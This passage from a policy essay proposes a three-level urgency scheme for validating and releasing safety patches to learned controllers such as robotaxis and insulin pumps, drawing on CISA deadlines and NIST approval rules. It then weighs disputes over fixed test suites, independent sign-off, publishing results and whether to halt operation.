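A standard also shouldn't give a patch a lighter review just because it changes few parameters. The update that badly damaged one of Li and colleagues' planners changed less than 1% of its parameters, while ISAR changed all of a controller's parameters without losing a verified region. The standard should instead judge the size of a change by which situations it can affect, how far the output moves in them, and how many scenarios go from pass to fail.

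NIST's rule on independent approval carries over well, provided the approver sees the individual negative flips and not only an average.

### A scheme with three levels of urgency

The scheme below combines the evidence and rules described so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. Its deadlines follow CISA's directive. Most of the other numbers are judgements that a maker should adjust to its own product.

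CISA sets deadlines for dealing with a flaw according to whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to deal with the most serious flaws, two weeks for many others and up to two months for the least serious. The short deadlines are already in use. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

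For a learned controller, the questions could be:

- Can the hazard still occur with the interim measure in place?
- Has it already happened, or has someone exploited it?
- Could one person trigger it on many units?
- Could it kill or seriously injure someone?

Level 1 applies if the answer is yes to the first question, the last question, and at least one of the others. Level 2 covers every other hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone. Level 3 is for faults that could cause only minor harm.

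| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the fix | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Minimum evidence before release | The old version fails and the new one passes the original case and its variations; no negative flip in a core suite that could cause serious injury; a run on production hardware; a rehearsed way to remove or disable the patch | Level 1 evidence, the full regression suite, and a search for new failures (or new attacks, for a security fix) | Level 2 evidence, tests on a track or test bench, and shadow mode |
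| Largest first stage | 1% of units, or a single unit in a small fleet | 5% | 10% |
| Who signs | The safety officer on duty and an engineer who did not work on the patch; a board of three within 3 days; an outside assessor within 14 | A board of at least three, one of them independent of the developers; an outside assessor before restrictions end | A board of at least three, one of them independent of the developers |
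| Tests that can wait | The rest of the regression suite, for 3 days; searches for new failures and attacks, for 14 days | Track or bench tests for conditions still off limits, for 30 days | Tests that need a season or place not yet available, until the controller operates there |
| Approval expires | 14 days after release | 30 days after release | At the next scheduled release, or after six months |
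| What reopens the case | One repeat of the hazard, a serious regression, or a failed or overdue test | The same | Repeats more frequent than the maker predicted, a serious regression, or a failed or overdue test |

The evidence row starts with the old version failing the test because a pass means little if the faulty version also passes. The core suite contains scenarios where a failure could injure someone. The hardware run could catch faults like the one in Tesla's 2021 release, which appeared only after the computer woke from standby. Level 3 covers the least serious hazards but requires the most evidence, because even a patch for a minor fault can introduce a dangerous regression and there is time to look for one.

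Level 1 has the smallest first stage because it has the least evidence behind it. A more urgent patch should have a shorter first stage, not a larger one. The stage could last, for example, two hours at level 1, two days at level 2 and a week at level 3. In the fleet of 10,000 cars, those stages would have about a 2%, 63% and 99.9% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once per 10,000 hours, if the level 1 cars drive for the whole two hours. A level 1 release therefore depends heavily on later stages and on the maker's ability to stop them quickly.

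Two signatures match NIST's minimum for a low-impact system. A controller that can seriously injure people has a higher impact, so a board of three has to review the decision within three days. CISA's guidance sets a similar limit of 48 to 72 hours for reporting on the response to the most urgent flaws. At level 1, the outside assessor comes in later because the hazard is still causing harm.

At level 1, the maker can postpone the rest of the regression suite only if it keeps the controller out of the situations those tests cover. A maker that can rent enough computers to run the whole suite within hours may have little to postpone. Keeping the controller away from unknown failures is harder, because nobody knows where they might be. The search for them should begin before the release and continue during it. Releasing the patch before the search is finished is justifiable only if the known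 hazard is likely to do more harm than a regression the search might find.

The expiry dates extend Souppaya and Scarfone's advice on temporary measures to the approval. Without an expiry date, a maker could leave the remaining tests undone and treat an emergency approval as permanent. When an approval expires, units should return to the interim measure or to a tested backup, such as a fixed background rate on an insulin pump, until the maker completes the tests. They should not return to the faulty version.

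A single repeat reopens a serious case because, after Waymo's freeway fix, its cars had eight more incidents and were still using freeways. In line with NIST's new control, the maker should also have to find the cause of the repeat before lifting the restriction again.

Suppose cars using a car-following controller have hit two motorcycles at dusk and seriously injured a rider, which makes this a level 1 case. The same afternoon, the maker stops its cars from driving between an hour before sunset and an hour after sunrise. If tests show that the fault appears only in low light, the case moves to level 2 and the maker has 14 days. It can postpone track tests on wet roads at night, as long as the cars don't drive in those conditions until they pass the tests. If a car then hits a motorcycle at noon, the case returns to level 1. CISA's deadlines can change similarly, such as when an agency takes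 a system off the internet.

The standard must also define when a time limit begins. A 14-day limit that began when Waymo decided on its school-bus hotfix would have excluded most of the delay, which came before that decision. Starting the limit at the first confirmed event would include that delay, but the maker might then have to begin work before it knew the cause. In its guidance, CISA tells staff to collect evidence before they apply critical patches, and a maker should likewise save the logs and exact software version from affected units before an update overwrites them.

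Before adopting such a scheme, a maker can check whether it could have met the scheme's deadlines for its last few faults. The maker should also name a deputy for everyone who signs, since emergencies can happen at weekends.

### Disputes over what to require

A fixed list of tests is quick to use, makes results from different companies easier to compare, and leaves less room for argument when people are tired. But someone has to write the list before the next fault appears, so it may not cover that fault. A list of school-bus tests could easily have left out the case where a remote worker gives a wrong answer, which preceded a Waymo car's illegal pass in January 2026. Developers may also train a controller to pass the listed tests without making it safer in general.

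UL 4600 instead requires a safety argument (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020). Such an argument can address the cause of a particular fault, but it takes time to write and skill to judge. People who need a patch to pass may also convince themselves that a weak argument is sound. It seems best to combine a fixed core test suite, covering behaviour that every patch must preserve, with a short argument about the specific patch's effects. The maker can write most of the argument in advance.

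Independent sign-off raises a similar conflict. An outsider may need days to understand an unfamiliar controller while the hazard continues, but the maker's own staff may want to resume service and may share the developers' assumptions. The maker can avoid much of the delay by retaining an assessor who already knows the system, keeps a sealed set of scenarios and can start within hours. Even this may be too slow at level 1, so the scheme initially accepts sign-off from an independent colleague.

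People also disagree about whether makers should publish their validation results. Outsiders cannot check whether a fix worked without figures such as the incident counts, which were confidential in the school-bus case. Publication would also help other makers look for the same fault. But detailed results could reveal trade secrets or help attackers find units that don't yet have the patch. Developers could also train on published scenarios, which would ruin them as tests. Fear of lawsuits might lead some companies to test less.

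Most of these objections concern the details, so a maker could publish summary figures and give the regulator the rest. The figures would include the numbers of scenarios, negative flips and postponed tests, and the rate of repeats after release. For a security fix, the maker could withhold its description of the attack until every unit has the patch.

The last dispute is whether a maker should have a right to release an urgent patch early or a duty to stop operating until the patch is ready. A maker that risks punishment for a regression, but not for a slow repair, may test for too long. A right to release early would protect a maker that followed the emergency procedure. A duty to stop would protect the public from both the old fault and a hasty patch, and the lost revenue would give the maker a reason to finish quickly. But this duty might also tempt the maker to play down the fault so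 that it could keep operating.

CISA's directive lets agencies fix a vulnerable system, disable it or remove it from the internet, according to Satter. An agency without a good patch can therefore meet the deadline without installing a bad one. A robotaxi company could likewise park its cars, which would move the case from level 1 to level 2. But some passengers would then travel with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and some patients and power grids cannot safely go without a controller.

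A standard could therefore require makers to stop at level 1 unless they can show that stopping, or switching to a backup, would be more dangerous than releasing the patch early. Each maker should have to make that comparison before any fault appears, because during an emergency it will have a financial reason to conclude that its service must continue.
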